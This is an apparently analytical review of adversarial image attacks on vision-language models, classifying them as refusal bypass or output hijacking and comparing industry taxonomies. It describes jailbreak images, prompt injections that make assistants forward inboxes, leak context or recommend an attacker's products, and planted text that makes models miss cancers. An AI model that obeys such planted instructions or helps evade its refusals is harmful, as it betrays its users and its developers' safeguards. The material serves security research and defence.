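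The best image made the model answer as if the tower were in Rome on 17 of 20 test questions (85%). When asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber, so it was doing more than repeating one sentence. But that image was made with no limit on how much each pixel could change. The rate fell to 40% with a limit of 32/255 and to 5%, or one question, with a limit of 8/255. The abstract therefore overstates this attack's results when it says that all four attacks exceed 80% and need only small changes to the image.

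### What the leak test involved

In the leak experiment, the model wrote text formatted as an email command, with a placeholder for the attacker's address. The personal assistant was hypothetical, so no software read that text or sent any data.

The leaked context was a single test instruction from Alpaca rather than an inbox or a long conversation, and it contained no private information. The 73% at 8/255 therefore measures how often an image could make LLaVA copy a short message into a command. Stealing data would also require an assistant that held private data, accepted commands in that exact format and was allowed to send that data to a stranger. The experiment does show that one image, made in advance, can make the model reproduce text the attacker has never seen.

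Bailey and colleagues also had access to LLaVA's weights, and their images failed on another model. Chen and colleagues judge that white-box image attacks like these are not a practical attack on leading commercial models.

### Later attacks on open models

The basic result has held up on newer open models. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues tried to force exact sentences from LLaVA, Phi-3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, using 500 combinations of prompt, picture and target text, and succeeded about 90% of the time. With a budget of 4/255, they also made each model deny that a clearly visible object was in a picture at least 98.97% of the time. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that targeted caption attacks still approached 100% success on LLaVA with its original vision encoder.

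A third party can also choose a refusal as the fixed text, in which case the attack aims to increase refusals, unlike a refusal bypass. At 4/255, Wang and colleagues made every model refuse at least 88.20% of 161 harmless picture questions that the models could normally answer. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes an altered image that makes a model give the same reply, such as an apology for being unable to help, to different questions from the user.

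Wang and colleagues also compared the two threats on the same models. LLaVA was the easiest to jailbreak with an unaltered image. It complied with 42.77% of the harmful requests in one set, while the other three models complied with less than 2%. But at 8/255, it was the hardest to hijack in two of the three task-switching tests. The researchers take this as a sign that the two problems are fundamentally different. The contrast is suggestive, but LLaVA was the easiest to hijack in the third test, at 98.90%, so the evidence from four models is mixed.

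Fixed text has a practical weakness for the attacker: a chatbot that gives the same strange answer to everything will soon alarm its user. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, dealt with this by making the target depend on the topic:

B(c) = the attacker's message, if the user has just asked about the chosen topic
B(c) = a normal, helpful reply, otherwise

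An image usually stays in the context for the whole conversation, so it can affect a reply long after the user has stopped discussing it. In one scenario, a user uploads a photograph of a landmark to find out where it is and gets the right answer. After talking about other things, the user asks which shares to buy, and the model recommends the attacker's choice.

They tested this with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on three recent open models, with targets that included a stock, a phone and a political party. An attack counted as a success only if the message appeared when the user raised the topic and no trace of it appeared before. Success rates varied, and Qwen3-VL generally resisted better than the older Qwen2.5-VL. The attack still worked on some images for every model and target, in some cases after more than 25 unrelated exchanges. A direct adaptation of their 2023 method failed almost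 completely after the first exchange. When the target was a car that doesn't exist, the models often made up reasons for buying it.

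## What each attacker controls, knows and can repeat

The main practical difference Carlini and colleagues named between a malicious user and a malicious third party was secrecy. A user who attacks his own chatbot doesn't need to hide anything from anyone in the conversation, while a third party may have to work within stricter limits. They also treated the attacker's goal separately from the attacker's position. They chose toxic output as their own goal mostly because a program can check for it, and either attacker might want that output.

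Most of the other differences come from who writes which part of the context. Let s be the operator's standing instructions, u the user's message and x the image. The man with the poison question chooses both u and x, so he can look for the pair that maximises

P(useful answer | s, u, x)

The bicycle seller chooses only x. He doesn't know what the buyer will ask, so he needs an image that does well on average over the messages she might send:

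average over u of P(B(s, u) | s, u, x)

where B(s, u) is the output he wants in that context. Neither man normally sees s, and neither can edit the markers that chat software puts around each message.

| | User who wants a forbidden answer | Third party who hijacks an honest user's model |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the prompt | Writes it, and can reword it to suit the image | Normally none |
| Knowledge of the context | Knows his own messages | Has to guess the user's messages |
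| Need for stealth | None in his own session, though the provider may inspect uploads | The user must not notice the image or become suspicious of the reply |
| Access to the model | Chooses the model and can query it | Has to attack whatever model the user has |
| Attempts | Many, until the provider blocks him | Often one per viewer |
| Victims | Whoever he harms with the answer | Potentially everyone whose model reads the image |
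| Success | Any answer he can use | The output he chose, sometimes to the exact character |

A seller who guesses which assistant his customers use can open an account there and test his photograph as often as he likes, but he can't test it in a customer's conversation. If the model's weights are public, either attacker may have them too.

### The cost of not knowing the question

*Attention Hijacking* measured how much an attack weakens when a third-party attacker can't see the user's question. The researchers altered images by up to 16/255 to force a fixed reply to one question, then tried the same images with other questions. They counted only exact matches to the target reply as successes. On the open model InternVL-2.5, a standard attack succeeded 92.8% of the time with the original question, 34.1% with a reworded version and 3.5% with an unrelated question.

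They traced the failures to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The attack kept working when the reply drew mainly on the image tokens, and failed when the new question regained its influence. Their own method pushes the model to attend to the image throughout the reply. It succeeded 95.7% of the time with unrelated questions, but only about two thirds of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. So a third party with the weights can overcome much of the disadvantage of not knowing what the user will ask. Bailey and colleagues also did this, by optimising over thousands of sample requests.

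*Attention Hijacking* adapted the standard attack to jailbreaks. The adapted attack succeeded on 96% of the harmful requests it was optimised for and 46.2% of other harmful requests. A user who wants a forbidden answer can avoid this drop, because he knows his question and can make an image for it.

### Why the perturbation budget matters mainly for hijacking

A perturbation budget restricts the attacker to a subset of all possible images. The best image in that subset can't have a lower loss than the best image overall, so stealth can only make the optimisation harder. In Bailey and colleagues' tests, a limit of 8/255 made the leak less reliable and almost eliminated the false claim about the Eiffel Tower.

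The seller accepts this drawback because the buyer may look at the photograph, and coloured noise all over it could put her off. Bailey and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an attacker has to trick a person into sending the image to a model. The limit matters less if an assistant browses alone and nobody sees the picture, though the reply can still reveal the attack.

An attacker attempting a jailbreak has no such reason to limit changes to the image, so Bailey and colleagues call the unrestricted case the most relevant for jailbreaks. They also tested small limits on the changes, as is customary in robustness research. A provider might scan uploads for suspicious images, but the size limit is a poor measure of what a scanner would catch, because software may detect changes that people overlook and accept images that people find bizarre.

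A jailbreak that works only with large changes to the image is thus still a threat, but a hijack that needs them may fail as soon as someone looks at the picture. The same success rate at 64/255 would therefore indicate a smaller threat for a hijack than for a jailbreak.

### Many tries or many viewers

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time. A user who makes 50 independent attempts gets at least one success with probability

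1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

and has a better than even chance after 14. A third party who posts one image that 10,000 people's models read, with one chance at each, can expect

10,000 × 0.05 = 500 victims.

If the third party wants one particular person's inbox, his chance of getting into it is still only 5%. A model that resists 95% of attacks could therefore protect a single target fairly well and still be unsafe against a user who keeps trying or an image that many people see.

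The figure of 92% depends on the assumption that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the model always answers 5% of harmful requests and never answers the rest. The average success rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts at one request succeed with probability 5%, not 92%. In general, if p is the success rate for a given request, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

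1 − average of (1 − p)⁵⁰ over all requests

which is highest when every request has the same p. Carlini and colleagues removed the randomness from their models' replies altogether, and in that setting repeating the same input gains nothing.

In Azulay and colleagues' tests of repeated image jailbreaks, retrying helped, but much less than it would have if attempts were independent. Given five attempts, GPT-5.2 complied with 14.4% of requests, while independence would predict 39% from its single-attempt rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9%, compared with a predicted 56%. A user can improve his chances more by changing the wording or the image than by repeating the same request, though every attempt also gives the provider another chance to notice him.

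For the third party, the expected number of victims is 500 whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the actual number would nearly always fall between 430 and 570. But if all the viewers use the same model, and the image has a 5% chance of working on that model at all, there will be 10,000 victims or none. Real outcomes probably lie between these two cases, since viewers use different models and ask different things.

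### Optimised images on unfamiliar models

Bailey and colleagues tested whether their fixed-string images transfer between models. Images made on LLaVA never produced the attacker's sentence on BLIP-2, another open model, nor did images made on BLIP-2 work on LLaVA. They then optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2, even though they had picked the training run that looked best for BLIP-2.

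The image did have some effect on BLIP-2, where the loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If the loss is averaged per token, as is usual, the typical probability of each correct token rose from e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7% to at most e⁻³ ≈ 5%. A sentence of 15 tokens at 5% each has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so a test that requires the exact sentence can't detect the improvement. Bailey and colleagues took the falling loss as a sign that more models in the training set might help.

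Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, including Bailey, tested that idea for jailbreaks in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they had built, and put no limit on the changes to the image. Claude 3 Opus judged the replies, scoring them highly only if they were both harmful and useful to the person asking.

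Each image jailbroke the model it was optimised on but hardly affected any other model, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Images optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

The exceptions involved near-copies. When two models started from the same weights and one received extra training data, an image made on one raised the other's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. Using eight near-copies of a target to make the image brought the score close to its maximum, except when the target had been trained with a different procedure. Attackers rarely have near-copies of a closed model, but they may well have one of a product whose operator trained a public model a little further.

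### Why images might fail to transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation. They start with a model that turns an input into a vector of H numbers, its internal representation, and computes its output from that vector. A second model computes exactly the same function, but its vectors are rotated relative to those of the first. Any change to the input affects both models equally. But if an attacker adds a vector δ to the representation itself, the effects are

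w · δ in the original model and w · Qδ in the other

where w is the original model's list of output weights and Q is the rotation. If the rotation is random and δ is the best attack on the original model, the effect on the other model is on average about √(2/πH) times as large, and as likely to help the attacker as to hinder him. With H = 4,096, that is 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that images act more like changes to the representation than changes to the input, because each VLM's projection layer converts pictures into vectors in its own way. Text jailbreaks transferred between the kind of VLMs Schaeffer and colleagues had studied, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model. The attack also transferred when the researchers skipped the encoder and projection layer and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. An outsider can't normally do that, since he can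 only submit a picture.

The rotation model is a simplification, as the researchers acknowledge, and they didn't test models that process images and text together from the start. The rotation model also doesn't rule out an attack image that uses features many models interpret alike, such as the shapes of letters.

### The claim of a universal, transferable jailbreak

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) reports a single image that jailbreaks many models on many requests. The method, UltraBreak, makes the image using one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. It favours patterns that survive changes to the picture and rewards replies with roughly the right meaning, whereas earlier attacks required particular words. The image contains shapes that resemble text, which may help because developers train many VLMs to read.

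The attack also rewords the user's request to encourage compliance. Cui and colleagues tested the reworded requests without the image, which separates the effect of the rewording from that of the image. The table gives percentage success rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Plain request | Reworded, no image | Reworded, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92 | 10.38 | 71.92 |
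| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.00 | 0.38 | 35.77 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.12 | 2.12 | 30.00 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.35 | 91.15 | 92.88 |

The wording accounted for nearly all of the effect on LLaVA, but the image made a large difference on the other three models. The similarity of the Qwen models can't fully explain this, because GLM, one of the three, comes from a different company and a separate model family.

The results on closed models are weaker. On three small commercial models, the average success rate rose from 20.00% to 32.26%. On GPT-5 it rose from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. Judging from the percentages, these tests used about 50 requests, so the change on GPT-5 amounts to one request. The starting rates were probably high because Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid being blacklisted by the providers. They attribute the poor transfer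 to the difference in size between these models and the one they used to make the image.

### Whether the results conflict

| | Bailey and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed string | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| Image made on | One or two open models | One to eight open models | One open model |
| Tested on | BLIP-2 and LLaVA | Over 40 open models | Open and closed models |
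| Prompt | Ordinary requests | Harmful requests | Reworded harmful requests |
| Success | Exact sentence | Harmful and useful reply | Harmful reply, as judged by a classifier |
| Transfer | None | Little or none, except to near-copies | Substantial on open models, little or none on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The papers by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly allowed that transferable attacks might exist, and that optimising the image differently might change the result. Cui and colleagues did optimise it differently. They also confirmed that the older procedure of Qi and colleagues fails on unfamiliar open models. On AdvBench, images made that way succeeded 5.61% of the time, compared with 5.96% for no attack.

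Part of the remaining gap may come from scoring. Cui and colleagues judged replies with a classifier from the HarmBench project. Schaeffer and colleagues had tried a HarmBench classifier and dropped it because its labels often differed from their own reading of the replies. But Cui and colleagues also graded how specific and convincing the replies were on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen-VL-Chat's average rose from 0.02 to 0.55, so lenient scoring is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

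Schaeffer and colleagues had already seen the scoring problem in another team's work. That team claimed that its attack transferred, but it had counted every reply that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success and reported no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target model one of that team's example requests without an image, they got nearly the same harmful answer.

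Other evidence from 2026 suggests that jailbreak images can transfer to closed models to some degree. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average success rates of 17.0% on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro for images made on Qwen-VL with a budget of 32/255. An earlier image attack scored between 5.9% and 11.6% on the same models. These models are now old, but the optimised images of Zhang and colleagues beat FigStep by about 25 percentage points on the much newer GPT-5.6. The failure on GPT-5 may therefore be due more to UltraBreak than to large models in general.

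None of this shows that a hijack would transfer. UltraBreak relies on a reworded request, and a third party can't reword the buyer's message. It also benefits from a loose target. When Cui and colleagues required particular words instead, success on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 35.77% to 2.88%. A seller who only wants a warm recommendation could perhaps use a loose target, but someone who needs an exact web address or a valid command could not.

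A third party may have more success changing what the model recognizes in a picture. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports images that make commercial models give a caption of the attacker's choice. Bailey and colleagues had already distinguished earlier caption attacks, which change a picture's apparent contents, from their own images, which act as hidden instructions. A seller might use a caption attack to make a rusty bicycle pass for a new one, but it wouldn't make the assistant forward an inbox. To do that, he could write the instruction legibly in the picture, which avoids the transfer problem.

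## Cases that are hard to classify, and competing definitions

The man with the poison question and the bicycle seller are easy to tell apart. Other attacks resemble both, and three questions help to sort them:

- Who chose the goal?
- Does the user want the output?
- Whose rule does the attack defeat: the developer's, the operator's or the user's?

A person can choose the goal without making the image. If the man downloads a working attack image that a stranger built and shared on a forum, he still chose the goal by deciding to ask about poison. A person wants the output if they ask for it or try to get it. A rule can be a ban, such as the one on helping poisoners, or an ordinary instruction, such as the buyer's request to find a bicycle.

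| Case | Who chose the goal | Does the user want the output? | Whose rule fails | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks about poison | User | Yes | Developer's | Refusal bypass |
| A seller's photograph makes an assistant forward an inbox | Third party | No | User's | Output hijacking |
| An image makes a model abuse an honest user | Third party | No | User's and developer's | Output hijacking |
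| A third party's image removes refusals in an honest user's session | Both, in part | Yes, if she asks for something the model would refuse | Developer's | Mixed |
| A user extracts the operator's hidden instructions | User | Yes | Operator's | Refusal bypass, if the model would have refused |
| A user gets a false promise from a shop's chatbot | User | Yes | Operator's | Often neither |
| A hijack triggers an action the model would refuse | Third party | No | User's and developer's | Mixed |

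### An image that makes a model abusive

Carlini and colleagues tested whether an image could make a model abusive in an ordinary conversation. They took harmless exchanges from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and added an image of random noise. A program then adjusted the pixels for up to 500 rounds, with no real limit on the changes, to make the reply begin with a particular toxic phrase. The researchers optimised only the opening because they had found that a model that starts with harmful text tends to continue that way.

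The attack succeeded every time on all four models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. By contrast, the two text-search methods tested, using 30 tokens, got such phrases out of the language model Vicuna at most 8% of the time. LLaVA needed the smallest changes to the image. Carlini and colleagues call it ten times as vulnerable as the others, but the average distances they report differ only by a factor of about three to four and a half.

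A reply counted as toxic if it contained the target phrase anywhere. In one reply from the text experiments, Vicuna swore at the user and then added that it was joking, which still counted as a success. The 100% success rate therefore measures control over a few words, not how abusive the whole reply was.

If a third party plants an image that makes the model answer a user's ordinary question with an insult, the result is output hijacking, because the third party chose the output. The attack also defeats the developer's rule against abuse, but it isn't a refusal bypass, because the user made no request for the model to refuse.

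But a user could upload the same image himself to get a screenshot of a well-known chatbot swearing. Because he chose the goal and wants the output, this is a refusal bypass in spirit, although he never put his request into words.

In a few other examples, the user did ask for the harmful content in words. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, the model wrote a mild one, but with an attack image it wrote a very abusive one. When asked how to get away with murder, it refused at first but complied when given an attack image. These examples belong in the same category as the poison question. The advice on murder was poor, which the researchers attributed to the model's limited ability.

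### A stranger who removes the refusals

Suppose a third party posts a picture that makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and an honest user's assistant opens it. She may notice nothing while she asks about bicycles. Later in the conversation, she asks for a dangerously strict diet, and the model writes one that it would normally decline to write.

The victim chose the request, but the third party chose to stop the model from refusing it. The attack doesn't fit the definition of refusal bypass, because she isn't the attacker. It doesn't quite fit output hijacking either, because she asked for the diet. The third party did choose a target behaviour, though, which was for the model to reply as it would without its safety training. Bailey and colleagues ideally wanted the same behaviour for their jailbreak. The case is mixed because the attacker controls a rule for producing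 replies, while the victim supplies the request that makes the rule dangerous. He has little to gain from her diet, but he might want to embarrass the developer or follow up with an instruction that the model would otherwise have refused.

### Users who attack the operator

Operators usually hide their standing instructions from users. A user may want to read them, a competitor might copy them, and an attacker might search them for weaknesses. If the operator has told the model to keep them secret and an image gets it to reveal them, the attack formally meets the conditions for refusal bypass. But the operator made the rule and bears the loss, and the text may be harmless to everyone else.

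As in a context leak, the model must copy text the attacker has never seen. But the user reads the copy himself, so he can tolerate errors that would make an email command fail.

MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* treats this as a technique of its own, and notes that an attacker may also find the instructions in a configuration file, without deceiving the model at all. (MITRE is an American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.)

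A case is harder to classify when a customer uploads a doctored photograph to a shop's chatbot, which then promises him a new bicycle for one pound. He chose the goal and wants the output, so this isn't output hijacking. But selling a bicycle too cheaply endangers nobody, and the developer's safety training gives the model no reason to refuse. The photograph bypassed a refusal if the operator had forbidden discounts and the model would otherwise have obeyed, but there was no refusal to bypass if nobody had forbidden them. The shop loses the same amount either way if its staff or software let the sale go through.

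The answer changes if a rival posts a photograph that makes the chatbot offer everyone the same price. The customers may like the price, but the rival chose it and they didn't ask for it, so this is output hijacking, with the operator as the main victim.

### A hijack that runs into a refusal

Some actions are so plainly harmful that a model may refuse them whoever gives the order. A third party who wants the assistant to write malware and send it to the user's colleagues has to divert the model from her task and also get past its refusal. If h is the probability that the image makes the model take up the third party's task, and r is the probability that it then refuses because of what the task involves, the attack succeeds with probability

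h × (1 − r)

With invented values of h = 0.6 and r = 0.9, the success rate is 6%. If the image also weakens refusals, so that r falls to 0.5, the success rate rises to 30%. The attacker's goal is to hijack the output, but one step of the attack is a refusal bypass. Testing either step alone would overstate the danger.

MITRE's catalogue allows for such combinations. Its *LLM Jailbreak* entry includes attackers who jailbreak a model to use its tools, and its *LLM Prompt Injection* entry includes injections that bypass the model's defences.

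Many hijacks never trigger a refusal. Fogel (2025), writing for the AI security vendor Pillar in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, compares a jailbreak to climbing a hill, because the attacker works against the model's training, and an indirect prompt injection to going downhill. An email assistant forwards emails as part of its normal work, so an injected instruction to do so is a problem only because of its source.

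### How Willison and Schulhoff separate the terms

People who work on these attacks mostly use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", and they disagree about the boundary between them. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", objected in a March post to people using it for jailbreaks. In that post, part of his series *Prompt injection* (2025), he reserves the term for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt. He uses "jailbreaking" for attacks that get around the safety filters built into the model itself.

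Willison's main reason is that the stakes differ. He thought jailbreaks mostly risked embarrassing screenshots, and had not heard of a real crime that depended on one. The damage from prompt injection depends on what the application can do, so it can be serious when an assistant has access to email. He also worried that people who dislike "censored" models would dismiss prompt injection as a censorship issue, when it concerns the security of their own data.

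He concedes that the two overlap a good deal. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in a prompt, so a prompt injection can jailbreak them, and jailbreak techniques can defeat defences against prompt injection.

Willison's definition of prompt injection is broader than output hijacking because the untrusted text may come from the user. It includes the customer who tricks the shop's chatbot, since the customer's message is combined with the operator's instructions. Willison's definition depends on which text the application can trust, while the three questions above concern who wanted the result.

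Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, once held the view that Willison opposes. He explained in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) that he had taken prompt injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking to mean the special case in which the bad thing broke a company's terms of service. He had found no agreed definitions when he wrote a paper on the competition, and had relied on what he took to be the common usage.

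Schulhoff changed his mind after a discussion on X, which began when the researcher Riley Goodside presented an attack that used invisible text and someone asked whether it counted as prompt injection. Willison's answer persuaded Schulhoff that prompt injection and jailbreaking were distinct problems. The later version on his company's site, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, defines prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions with untrusted input, and jailbreaking as getting unintended output from a model that has no such instructions.

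That last condition is too strict for most products. A commercial chatbot usually has standing instructions, so hardly any attack on one would be a pure jailbreak. Schulhoff's example of prompt injection also has features of both attacks. Instead of describing himself, a visitor to a book recommendation site tells the model to write a violent threat. If the model obeys, it both departs from the operator's task and breaks the developer's safety rules.

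### Where NIST, OWASP and MITRE put jailbreaking

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In January 2024, Willison complained that the edition of the time wrongly made jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. The current edition (NIST, 2025) uses "direct prompting attack" for any attack in which the attacker is the system's main user. Jailbreaking is one subset, and direct prompt injection, in which the user adds instructions to more trusted ones, is another. Indirect prompt injection is a separate class.

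NIST classifies the attacker's aim separately from the technique, so one technique can appear under several aims. An attacker may want to disrupt the service, make the system produce what they want, obtain restricted information, or get around limits on harmful use, which NIST calls misuse enablement.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks the main risks for applications that use language models. Its 2025 list called jailbreaking a form of prompt injection, according to both Fogel and Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* The next list, published on 4 August 2026, kept prompt injection in first place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

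SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* names ten categories, none of which is jailbreaking. One is "hidden context exposure", which seems to be where stolen instructions would belong. A summary by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, puts both direct and indirect jailbreaks under prompt injection, so OWASP still seems to group the two together.

Fogel says that MITRE also merges prompt injection and jailbreaking, but the entry number he gives belongs to MITRE's separate entry for jailbreaks. That entry also covers attackers who change a model's weights, which no definition of prompt injection would include. MITRE still blurs the boundary, because *Direct*, its entry for injections by a user, gives harmful content as an example of what the user may want.

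Applied to three of the cases above, the vocabularies give these results:

| Vocabulary | Poison question | Shop's false promise | Seller's photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| NIST | Jailbreaking | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| MITRE | Jailbreak, perhaps also direct injection | Direct injection | Prompt injection |
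| Bailey and colleagues | Hijack | Hijack | Hijack |
| By who wants the output | Refusal bypass | Often neither | Output hijacking |

### The case for a single category

Bailey and colleagues reasonably call all four of their attacks hijacks, because they produced every one with Behaviour Matching and changed only the target behaviour. They define a hijack as an attack that uses untrusted input to control a model in undesirable ways, and their examples range from leaking a user's data to helping the user commit crimes. Both examples fit the definition, because a developer has no more reason to trust a malicious user's image than a stranger's.

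The two threats may also share an underlying weakness. NIST attributes many attacks to models receiving instructions and data through one channel. Willison describes research on "role confusion", in which a model uses a passage's style to infer who wrote it. Text in a misleading style could make the open model gpt-oss-20b override its safety training. When the researchers changed the style of such text but kept its meaning, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 61% to 10%. They also consider role confusion a key obstacle to stopping prompt injection.

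Attackers can also use the same methods for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Willison reports that a team of 14 researchers used the same general search techniques to break 12 published defences against these attacks, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

On this view, the attacker's purpose is a detail he adds at the end. If developers could make models immune to altered pixels, both kinds of optimised image would stop working, so a researcher looking for that fix has little reason to separate them.

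### What a common method leaves out

Attacks that use the same mechanism can harm different people. If a user asks Carlini and colleagues' model for a vile letter, the victim is the neighbour, whereas an image that makes the model insult someone who asked an ordinary question harms the person asking.

The tests of success also differ. The letter-writer can use any letter that is nasty enough, whereas the program in the toxicity experiment checked for a particular phrase. Bailey and colleagues' unrestricted jailbreak image often made the model output the target sentence without helping the user.

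The attacks also differ in which defenses work against them. A filter for abusive language could catch both the letter and the insult, but it would miss a polite recommendation of the seller's bicycle. A rule that the model must ignore instructions in images might stop the recommendation, but it wouldn't stop the man with the poison question, because he gives the instruction himself.

Output hijacking and refusal bypass don't entirely share a mechanism either. Bailey and colleagues' text search usually defeated refusals but never produced a leak. The research on role confusion concerned the style of written text and doesn't explain why altered pixels work.

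### What each classification is good for

Bailey and colleagues' broad term "hijack" suits research on how inputs control models because it keeps attention on the flaw these attacks share. It is a poor basis for estimating harm, because a success rate for "hijacks" could describe either users getting what they asked for or users losing their email.

Willison's distinction is the most useful to someone building an application. It focuses on where untrusted text joins trusted instructions, and it covers the shop's false promise, which falls between refusal bypass and output hijacking. But it uses the same name for the dishonest customer's attack and the attack on the bicycle buyer, even though the user is the attacker in the first case and the victim in the second.

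OWASP's single heading works as a warning to developers who might otherwise ignore the whole subject, but it makes the ranking harder to interpret. According to TechFeed, practitioners' votes make up about 75% of the weight in the 2026 list, and incident data the other 25%. Because jailbreaks and planted instructions share the top entry, readers can't tell from the ranking which of them worries practitioners more.

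NIST's scheme is probably the best of these for recording incidents, because it separates the attacker's route from the attacker's aim. The picture that disables the model's refusals for an honest user counts as indirect prompt injection aimed at misuse, and the theft of the instructions counts as a direct attack on restricted information. MITRE's entries suit an investigator who wants to list the steps of an attack in order, including a jailbreak inside a hijack.

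The distinction between refusal bypass and output hijacking depends only on whether the user is the attacker or a victim. A tester should measure how useful the harmful answer is when the user is the attacker (refusal bypass), and how reliably a third party can control the model's output when the user is a victim (output hijacking).

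## Why a harmless model can still harm its user when hijacked

A model that most people would call harmless can still be hijacked to harm its user. Suppose a model can't help a poisoner, either because its developer kept toxicology out of the training data or because it refuses every dangerous request, whatever the wording or accompanying picture. If the bicycle buyer uses this model as her assistant and it opens the seller's page, the doctored photograph can still compromise her inbox.

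The reasoning behind this has three premises:

1. The harm an output does depends on who relies on it and on what software does with it.
2. Text that breaks no content rule can harm the user if an attacker chose it.
3. Refusal training affects which requests a model answers, not whose instructions it follows.

If these premises hold, neither ignorance nor perfect refusals are enough to protect a user from a hijack.

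Consider a command to delete Thursday's appointment. It saves the buyer a minute if she asked for it. If the seller planted it to stop her from viewing someone else's bicycle, she misses the appointment. The command is the same in both cases, down to the last character. Let H(y, s) be the harm that output y does in situation s, where s includes who asked for the output, who relies on it and what software does with it. Then

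H(y, s₁) = 0 and H(y, s₂) > 0

for the same y. A content rule, such as a ban on instructions for making poison, looks only at y, so it has to treat both cases alike. It either blocks a command she wanted or lets through one she didn't want.

A content rule suits instructions for making a nerve agent much better than it suits deleting an appointment, because the instructions are dangerous almost regardless of who asked for them. A rule could also check whether the user asked for the deletion, but then the model would have to decide whose request counts. Refusal training doesn't teach it to do this, because that training concerns dangerous requests, and deleting an appointment isn't one.

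Developers also train models to ignore instructions in web pages and images. That training uses different examples from refusal training, and a model can do well at one task and badly at the other. Both adjust the same weights, though, so one may help the other a little.

### Two imagined systems

Two imagined systems separate the danger of a model's knowledge from the danger of a hijack.

The mail sorter is a small model that files someone's email and can search, forward and delete messages. It can answer almost no chemistry questions and couldn't write working malware. A user gains nothing by jailbreaking it, because any search engine would be more useful. But a third party who hijacks it could make it forward the user's password-reset message to the attacker. This only requires finding a message and filling in a command, which the model does routinely.

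The encyclopedia is a hypothetical model with expert knowledge of every subject. It refuses all dangerous requests, so nobody can jailbreak it, and it has no tools, so its only output is text on a screen. An attacker may still be able to make it tell its user that a cancerous mole is harmless, or that she has to log in again at an address the attacker controls.

| | Mail sorter | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
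| What a user gains by attempting a jailbreak | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| What a third party can do | Forward, delete or misfile email | Mislead the user |
| What limits the damage | The contents of the mailbox and the model's permissions | The user's willingness to act on what she reads |

Each system is safe against misuse by its own user but can harm that user when someone else controls its output. Real products usually fall between the two, with some dangerous knowledge, imperfect refusals and a few tools.

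### How much harm words can do

A hijacked answer can harm the encyclopedia's user if she doesn't judge it for herself. People often consult a model because they can't judge the matter themselves or don't have the time.

The clearest experiments come from medicine. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, tissue slides and photographs of skin. They planted text in the image, in an earlier image or in the accompanying prompt to make the model report that nothing was wrong. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model missed the cancer.

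| Model | Unaltered input | With planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

These 2024 models already made too many errors on unaltered images for a hospital to rely on them, and the planted text made all of them much worse. Doctors hope to read that an organ looks healthy, and no filter for dangerous content would stop the resulting statement. Clusmann and colleagues argue that blocking inherently harmful output, such as instructions for building weapons, is not enough to prevent these attacks.

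One of their results does count against a strict separation between general good behaviour and resistance to hijacking. When they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ethically, the share of successful attacks fell from 64.8% to 27.8%, but the same instruction didn't help the other three models. It may have worked on Claude because hiding a tumour from a doctor is obviously wrong. An appeal to ethics would probably help less against an instruction to forward an email, which looks like ordinary office work.

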